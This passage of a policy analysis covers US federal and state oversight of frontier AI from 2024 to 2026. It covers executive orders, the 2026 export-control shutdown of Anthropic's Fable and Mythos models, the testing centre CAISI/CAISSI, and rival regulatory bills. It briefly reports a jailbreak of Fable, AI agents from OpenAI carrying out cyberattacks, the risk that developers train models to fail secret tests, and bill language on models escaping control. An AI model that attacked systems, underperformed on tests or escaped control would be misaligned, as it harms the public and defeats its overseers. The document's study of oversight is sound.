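The order also provided no funding. Axios (2024) reported that agency staff were doing the new tasks on top of their existing jobs, and quoted White House official Ben Buchanan as saying "We didn't take things off their plate". Cohen and colleagues had described the same pattern at the Coast Guard and other agencies that received security duties after 2001. Agencies hired more than 150 AI specialists within six months, which may have eased the pressure somewhat.

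### The completion record

According to MeriTalk, the White House announced in January 2024 that agencies had finished every task due within 90 days of the AI executive order. Using public evidence, researchers at Stanford HAI could confirm 11 of the 21 tasks due by then that the White House counted as complete. At 180 days they could confirm 49 of 69, or 71 percent. Government Executive (2024) reported that GAO found agencies had met the requirements it reviewed, which covered AI management and hiring.

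Agencies may have finished some of the tasks that Stanford HAI could not confirm, but kept the work private for security reasons. The White House, by contrast, was assessing its own program. Some tasks were also under way before Biden signed the order, so the order was not solely responsible for them.

The larger weakness is that "complete" usually meant that an agency had published a document, set up a committee or started a process. The Treasury could finish its task by issuing a report, even if no bank read it. The figures are therefore fairly good evidence that a president can get dozens of agencies to produce work on time, but very weak evidence of whether AI became safer.

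The order still did better than Clinton's 1995 directive on terrorism, which agencies took more than five years to turn into a joint plan. Stanford HAI credited the order's clearer tasks, named officials and public reporting. Its researchers had also found that agencies carried out tasks in earlier AI orders more often when the tasks had deadlines. Clinton's directive was secret, so outsiders could not have checked agencies' progress in the same way.

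### The AI Safety Institute and the role of DHS

The order gave NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, 270 days to write guidelines for testing advanced models. The administration announced a new AI Safety Institute within NIST the same week. MeriTalk listed the institute among the order's main initiatives, but The Conference Board, a business research group, noted that the institute had a separate legal basis.

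Lawfare described the institute's purpose as making sure that leading models did not pose excessive risks to society. The institute had no power to do this directly. NIST writes technical standards that companies mostly follow by choice, and the institute needed a developer's agreement to test a model. OpenAI and Anthropic signed such agreements in August 2024. Putting the institute in NIST gave it technical colleagues and a good reputation with industry. But a company could refuse to take part, or could release a model despite a bad result.

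DHS became the coordinator for AI risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. Agencies that regulated these systems had to assess the risks every year and send the results to the secretary of homeland security, while CISA looked for dangers that crossed between sectors. DHS also had to build NIST's guidance on AI risk into its safety guidelines for the systems' owners, set up an advisory board of outside experts, and test whether AI could find and fix flaws in civilian government software.

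This was a reasonable use of a department that already dealt with many industries. But the guidelines were voluntary unless another agency made them mandatory, and independent regulators did not have to submit assessments. The arrangement therefore relied on handoffs from the sector regulator to DHS and often back again, much like the arrangements that had failed in 2001.

### The revocation

Biden's order had been in force for less than fifteen months when President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, with *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The revocation removed the legal basis for the AI Council and for developers' duty to report to Commerce. Another order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on January 31, required the president's advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

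The revocation did not affect powers granted by Congress. The FDA could still refuse a diagnostic program, and the FAA could still ground a plane. NIST's published guidelines remained available. The AI Safety Institute continued under a new name and with different priorities.

A statute would have stopped a president from abolishing an AI coordinator by executive order, just as one protects DHS, but it could not have made a president who disagreed with Biden's policy listen to the coordinator. Presidents can also issue orders faster than Congress can pass laws. Biden signed his AI order eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Congress had still passed no general AI law when Trump revoked the order.

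Regulations offer a middle course, since an agency usually has to issue a new rule to repeal an old one. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring AI developers to report regularly on their largest models. It had not finished the rule when Trump took office.

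## 2025 to 2026: who oversees advanced AI in the United States

The AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's office for testing advanced models, continued after Trump revoked Biden's AI order. In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would be the industry's main government contact for testing, which remained voluntary.

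In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave a group of companies access to Mythos, a model that could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response because he feared attacks on the financial system. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reported that he also helped get an executive order on AI and cybersecurity finished.

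### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed that order on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns tasks to about a dozen officials and bodies. Section 1 states the policy, Section 2 covers the defense of computer systems, Section 3 frontier models, and Section 4 crime.

| Task | Lead | Others consulted or coordinating | Deadline |
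|---|---|---|---|
| Put cyber defense of national security systems first | Committee on National Security Systems | None named | 30 days |
| Do the same for Defense Department systems | Defense Department | None named | 30 days |
| Issue directives to protect civilian agencies' systems, and help states and infrastructure operators get security tools | DHS, through CISA | White House budget office, national security adviser, National Cyber Director | 30 days |
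| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA | 30 days |
| Look for grant money for AI that detects flaws | White House budget office | National Cyber Director, CISA | 30 days |
| Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | None named | 60 days |
| Develop classified tests of models' hacking ability | Treasury, NSA and CISA jointly | National Cyber Director, White House science adviser, NIST | 60 days |
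| Decide that a model is covered | NSA director | National Cyber Director, White House science adviser, CISA director, others in the Defense Department | None |
| Design a voluntary framework for early access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA jointly | National Cyber Director, White House science adviser, NIST | 60 days |
| Give priority to prosecuting computer crime that uses AI | Attorney General | None named | None |

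CISA's tasks in Section 2 were close to its existing work, but the order added help for organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. That help could include access to the most capable models to find their own weaknesses.

Treasury's new clearinghouse was supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm the ones people found, and decide which to fix first. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that Treasury had not specifically asked Congress to fund the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. The order provided no new funds for any of its tasks.

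The director of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, makes the most important decision in Section 3. The director decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", based on secret tests of how well it can attack computer systems. Biden's order had based its threshold on the computing power used in training. Ability is a more direct measure of the danger, but developers cannot work out in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, so the new order lets them ask the government about a model while they are still building it.

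If a model is covered, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners, whom the developer and the government can choose together, may get the model well before the public does. Biden's order required developers to report on their own tests, while under Trump's, officials can get the model itself, which is more useful for testing, but only if the developer agrees. Section 3 states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

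The National Cyber Director, a White House official who advises the president on cybersecurity, appears in six rows of the table and leads none of them. Richard Clarke was in much the same position as counterterrorism coordinator in 1998. The order requires only consultation with NIST and does not mention CAISI, although CAISI already had testing agreements with developers. It names three equal leads for the framework but sets no procedure for settling disagreements among them.

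Three days later Trump signed a separate memorandum on AI in national security. In it, he directed the Defense and Energy departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on protecting data centers and advanced AI. The NSA therefore had related duties under two documents, with different partners in each.

### Anthropic's models and the export controls

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. The agencies had not yet designed the review framework. Anthropic had still told the government about the release several times, and nobody had objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

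Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable that week and found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about it. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised it with White House officials on June 11, during a call about another subject. The officials referred him to Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

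The two sides gave different accounts of Friday, June 12. White House officials told Politico they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort, according to Fortune (2026). The source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* listed Bessent, Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, among the officials who tried to persuade the company.

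Lutnick acted at Trump's direction. His letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., required a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

### The legal power behind the letter

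The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two powers that Lutnick's letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a license when its products might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

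Commerce had often sent private letters of this kind to companies that made computer chips or chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of the new letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world. Commerce had also never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over such use.

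Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal research group LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. The government's factual case was stronger. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services.

### How serious the jailbreak was

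In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor and essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said the jailbreak had found only a few simple, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, agreed that the government's response was out of proportion. Other experts wrote to the administration that competing models had the same weakness.

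A US official said the government had run its own tests, but it did not publish them, so outsiders could judge only Amazon's evidence. Another official told Axios that no other model was as dangerous as Mythos. If so, a jailbreak of Fable could matter more than the same jailbreak of a weaker model, even if Amazon's examples were harmless.

Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic before Jassy called. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow some military uses of its models. Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 organizations that would get Mythos, then added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, denied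 any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Still, the NSA's earlier lobbying suggests that the jailbreak gave some officials an opportunity to do what they already wanted.

### The return of the models

Anthropic's engineers had arrived in Washington by Sunday, June 14, for talks with CAISI, the NSA, Cairncross, the White House science office and Treasury's chief information officer. Axios did not list CISA, one of the framework's three leads under the June order, among the participants, but its list may be incomplete. One source told Axios that far more agencies took part than anyone would expect for a single technical problem.

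On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again and let Anthropic's foreign employees work on it. Fable stayed offline. According to the US official, CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes to the safeguards and asked for more. ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reported that the company built a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often.

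Anthropic said that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. This does not quite match the official's account, though CAISI could have thought the old safeguards strong overall and still wanted this one hole closed.

The agency heads gave their approval one by one. On June 30 Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required". This ended a standoff that *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) put at 18 days, and the models returned on July 1. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

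The letter affected other developers too. In June, OpenAI put its next model, GPT-5.6, on hold while it discussed the release with officials every day. An administration official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. Lutnick did not technically break the June order's promise not to create a licensing system, because that clause limited only what the order itself authorized. But developers deciding whether to join the voluntary review now knew what Commerce might do to a company that did not satisfy it.

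### A framework that stayed secret

The voluntary framework was due on August 1. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House announced the framework's completion on August 3. The White House did not release the document, the measures it would use to judge models, or the date when companies would start using the framework. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News (2026).

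The day after the announcement, officials met large technology companies at the White House. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the plan exempted lower-cost open models, which anyone can download and run. The exemption makes sense while these models are well behind the frontier, but if one catches up, its developer cannot withdraw it as Anthropic withdrew Fable, because other people will already have copies.

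A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the rules. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy helped the biggest companies because they had seen the framework and most open-source developers had not. Keeping some of the tests secret is reasonable, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and an attacker could learn from them. It is harder to see why the timetable, or the name of the official who makes each decision, should be secret.

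*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports, citing sources, that by October the government had used the reviews for leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Commerce Department was managing the reviews, although the June order had given it only a consulting role and had asked Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design the framework. Commerce was a practical choice because it had CAISI's testers and administered export controls.

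### CAISI becomes CAISSI

In the fall of 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

The center's work stayed much the same. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a body that signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also evaluates foreign models and works with the Defense and Energy departments, DHS and the intelligence agencies. Its duties also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.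 An office that promotes an industry abroad while testing its products at home has some reason to test them leniently, as the FAA had when it both regulated and promoted the airlines.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, described an office in some disorder. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The center's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would soften or suppress unwelcome findings, while others thought the connection could bring the center more influence and money.

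A tester close to the president can get a quick decision, as CAISI's part in the June talks showed. Its findings could also be altered, and this would be hard to detect from outside because the center had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped.

CAISSI continued to publish some work. In early December, NIST was inviting comments until February 22, 2027, on the center's draft advice for measuring how much an AI system adds to what a person can do. CAISSI had also issued advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. Earlier in 2026, under its old name, it had published assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The center's advice helps other testers, but hospitals and banks cannot learn from it what the center found when it examined an American model they use.

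### Rivalries and the Super Intelligence Force

Several officials competed for control of AI policy in 2026. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported a dispute between Bessent and Cairncross. Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. Two of the president's main AI advisers had left or were about to leave.

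By September the Commerce Department and the White House science office were also competing. Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that each organized its own day of an international summit, with its own celebrities. The White House called the story "fake news". The reports rely on unnamed officials, who may have wanted to damage rivals, but all describe uncertainty about who was in charge.

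On September 29 Trump hosted the heads of the leading AI companies and said they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. His administration did not explain how it would check whether they complied. On October 4 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Clayton would lead it and that it would answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Congress created Clayton's main job, director of national intelligence, after the September 11 attacks to coordinate the intelligence agencies.

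According to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, the task force's other members include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and Sacks. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is also a member. The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The report is due around February 1, 2027, if the 120 days began with the announcement.

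The members disagree about the main question. Curi reported that Bessent and Wiles favored some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, worried that new rules would slow development or protect the biggest companies from competition. Scott Kupor, the federal personnel director and a co-chair of the task force, thought fixed legislation could quickly become obsolete. He suggested the task force might recommend that different agencies each regulate part of AI.

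The task force is in a similar position to Tom Ridge's office in 2001. Its leaders have access to the president, but the announcement gave them no control over other agencies' budgets or legal powers. Several members run agencies with a stake in the outcome, so they may find it as hard to give up authority as the cabinet secretaries did over Ridge's border plan. Bringing them together could still settle some disputes, since Trump can overrule any member.

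### State laws and the December 2025 order

States had begun to regulate frontier models while the federal government relied on voluntary agreements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the main computing threshold in Biden's order. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

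Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025. It also requires large developers to publish safety plans, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. New York put its oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers. Both states gave the work to existing agencies. Neither requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

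Trump tried to stop states from regulating AI further. On December 11, 2025, he signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and a process for identifying laws that conflicted with federal policy. States with "onerous" laws could lose some federal funding. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) described the order as a way to protect innovation from the cost of complying with many different state laws.

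The order did not cancel any state law. Preemption normally requires a statute, or a regulation that a statute authorizes, and the president cannot create it by order. To block a state law, the government would have to persuade judges that it conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), writing for the law firm Latham & Watkins, expected legal obstacles and thought the order's full effect was uncertain. Even so, the threat of losing money might discourage a state from passing a new law.

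The complaint about differing rules has some merit, because a developer that has a serious incident may have to report it to two states, with different deadlines and perhaps different definitions of an incident. But Executive Order 14409 does not require developers to report incidents to any federal agency. If the courts struck down the state laws and Congress did not replace them, eliminating the duplicate paperwork would also deprive the public of the reports.

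### Sorting the problems

The table sorts the main problems of 2026 by type.

| Problem | Type |
|---|---|
| No agency has a clear legal power to require tests of a frontier model or stop its release at home | Gap |
| The June order's reviews cover models only because of their hacking ability | Partial gap |
| The June order does not require developers to report incidents | Gap, partly filled by states |
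| The NSA and CAISSI both test models' hacking ability | Overlap |
| Treasury's clearinghouse and CISA both deal with software flaws | Overlap |
| California and New York both require incident reports | Overlap |
| The government raised no objection to Fable, then demanded its withdrawal three days after release | Weak coordination |
| Three agencies had to design the review framework, but Commerce runs the reviews | Weak coordination |
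| CAISSI belongs to Commerce but informally reports to the White House | Weak coordination |

The most serious gap is the lack of power over releases, which the June episode partly hid. Export controls concern foreigners, so Lutnick's letter stopped Americans from using Fable only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A developer that checked its users' nationality could have kept selling the model to Americans, however dangerous it was. Anthropic objected to the letter but supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that Congress writes it into law with a fair and open procedure.

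The review focuses on hacking, but CAISI partly fills the gap by also testing for biological and chemical dangers. An AI model with average hacking ability that was unusually good at helping someone make a pathogen could still fall outside the June order, and CAISI could examine it only if the developer agreed.

The overlap between the NSA and CAISSI, which both test for hacking ability, is probably justified. The NSA knows from classified intelligence how foreign governments attack networks, while CAISSI has closer contact with developers, so they may notice different things. However, their agreement about Anthropic's first repairs is weaker evidence than two separate verdicts would be, because both took part in the same talks. Treasury's clearinghouse is harder to justify because CISA already helped companies fix software flaws. CISA was also short of staff after its losses in 2025, so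 a second office may compete with it for the same specialists.

CAISSI's small budget is a different kind of problem, because the center is already responsible for testing models but can't afford to do more of it. The framework's secrecy most resembles weak coordination, since developers cannot prepare for rules they have not seen.

Among coordination failures, the new reviews are most likely to prevent the kind that occurred before Fable's release. Anthropic had told the government about its plans, but no office was yet responsible for answering on behalf of all the others. A developer that joins the review can now get such an answer before release, but the June order does not make it binding on Commerce, which could still send another letter afterward.

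## 2026: competing plans for an AI regulator

No federal agency has a clear legal power to stop the release of a dangerous frontier model, and in 2026 members of Congress drafted several bills that would create that power. Anthropic's Mythos gave them one reason in the spring, and they had another by late August, after AI agents built by OpenAI carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. On September 16, ten representatives, three of them Republicans, wrote to House leaders asking them to act immediately. They pointed out that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which quotes the letter.

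Most of the detailed plans would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. They differ on its powers, who should test the models, and whether states could keep their own rules.

### Putting the testing center into law

No statute establishes the Commerce Department's center for testing advanced AI models, so a commerce secretary can rename, redirect or close it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The amended bill, H.R. 9363 (House Science Committee, 2026), would require the commerce secretary, acting through the under secretary for standards and innovation, to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days. A statute would make the center harder to abolish but would not by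 itself give it enough staff.

Obernolte was also working on a broader plan with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have let the commerce secretary appoint the center's director. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office, the center would have written voluntary guidelines and standards for AI security. FedScoop reported that the draft authorized $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, ten times its 2026 budget. The draft would also have put mandatory duties on the largest developers.

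In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. The Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that this would override a California law requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal plan for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good.

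### The FRONTIER Act in July

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the part of their draft on frontier models into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on bigger companies.

| Developer | Size over the past three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
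| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Publish a safety plan and follow it; hire a yearly auditor |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Hire a licensed assessor to judge whether the plan is good enough |

The assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, would be a private body with a government license. It could see a developer's unredacted records and would report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model would have to contribute to the incident by helping someone make or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful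 human oversight, or by escaping control.

Under the July bill, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules, license the assessors and receive the incident reports. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the position only in a single line of its definitions. The under secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, but no section of the bill sets up a staff or a budget. The bill also doesn't require the under secretary to have relevant experience, which Congress required of FEMA's head after Hurricane Katrina.

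The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the act.

### How an emergency order would work

The July bill would give its strongest power to the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary first but would not need the under secretary's agreement.

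The process starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgment. The secretary must warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary may choose the hearing officer, but must show the developer the information behind the order and prove that the evidence is adequate.

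A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and each extension requires a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could lead to ten years in prison.

Apart from constitutional claims, courts could review only a final order. The 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's Fable in June could therefore have happened under a provisional order, before any judge could rule on whether it was justified. Anthropic would still have been better off, because it could have demanded the government's evidence and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days.

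The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would help with the confusion in June, when a developer could not tell which office could stop its release. But Commerce could probably still impose export controls on a model for a different reason, such as spying by foreign governments.

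Open models are another weak point. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but it might not bind a stranger who had already downloaded a copy.

The bill would add a layer of oversight and let the FDA, the FAA and the other sector regulators keep their powers, but it does little to connect the layers. Only the under secretary and the attorney general would have a right to see an assessor's unredacted report and the evidence behind it. To learn how a model behaved before approving its use in a hospital or a cockpit, an agency would have to read the public version or ask Commerce for help.

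The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the bill aimed to override. Under the bill, states could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. They could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children and apply their general laws. This preemption was narrower than the June draft's, but it had no end date. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objected to the preemption and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

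### Trahan's revision and two stricter bills

In November Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal partner. It would set up an Office of AI Security in Commerce, which partly addresses the complaint that the July bill barely created an office. It also no longer overrides stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared it with two new proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would put a new regulator in Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act was the least prescriptive because it set no binding federal safety standards.

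Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and had a discussion draft ready by early December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

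Under the SAFE AI draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed other people.

The draft also covers the speed of AI development, which no earlier bill had addressed directly. The testing center could require companies to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this could in effect forbid fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their own successors. That is a lot of power for a center that had trouble keeping a director in 2026. Most of the measures would take 18 months to come into force,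 although the secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would leave the assessments to private organizations. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act relies on the government's own testers.

### Plans outside the Commerce Department

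Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chose the Energy Department as the regulator in their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a federal testing program. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, whenever the department asked. The energy secretary could propose raising or lowering the threshold, which the FRONTIER Act would let move in only one direction. Any change would have to wait for Congress to approve it by joint resolution.

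The Energy Department has some advantages for running the tests. Its national laboratories have supercomputers and staff with clearances to work on nuclear weapons, and it has less of a duty than Commerce to promote the software industry. But it has less experience with AI developers, who already work with Commerce's testing center.

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat in the House, has called for an independent agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The president appoints that commission's five members to staggered five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The commission decides who may build and run a reactor, so a close copy for AI would license frontier models before release. Khanna's call is much less detailed than the bills and leaves open important questions, such as what would need a license and how the agency would divide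 its work with sector regulators.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on September 18, would also replace some voluntary cooperation with mandatory requirements, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

The table compares the most detailed plans.

| Plan | Regulator's home | Who tests models | Strongest power | State laws on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
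| Great American AI Act, June draft | Commerce | Testing center | Mandatory duties for the largest developers | Three-year ban on regulating development |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Commerce | Licensed private assessors | Emergency orders lasting 45 or 90 days | Overridden on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, November | Commerce | Licensed private assessors | Blocking dangerous models | Stronger laws remain |
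| SAFE AI Act | Commerce | Government evaluators inside companies | Blocking releases and limiting the pace of development | Stronger laws remain |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce | Private assessors | Approval before release | Stronger laws remain |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy | Energy Department | Compulsory testing, with access to code and weights | No override |

### The retreat from preemption

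For most of 2026, proposals for a federal AI safety law were tied to preemption of state laws. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reported that the July bill's Republican sponsors promised uniform national standards to replace differing state rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a similar draft under negotiation in the Senate in September, which would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws.

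Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company agreed to revise the draft after similar complaints from other safety advocates.

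By December none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws. There is a reasonable argument that they gave up too much by leaving those laws in place. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the states' strictest proposals had failed and that the ones that became law mostly followed existing industry practice. If so, a federal law could copy and replace the state laws, sparing companies some duplicate work without weakening the rules much.

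But an act that overrides state laws takes effect even if the federal office meant to take over has no staff. Under the July bill, developers would have had a year before their first safety plans were due, and the new office would have started from nothing. A federal minimum avoids that gap, but it gives Republicans and AI companies less of what they wanted from a deal, and perhaps less reason to vote or lobby for one.

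### The case for an office inside a department

An office in the Commerce Department could start quickly, because the department already employs model testers and has agreements with developers. A cabinet secretary can also get a decision from the president in a day, and the public knows whom to blame for that decision.

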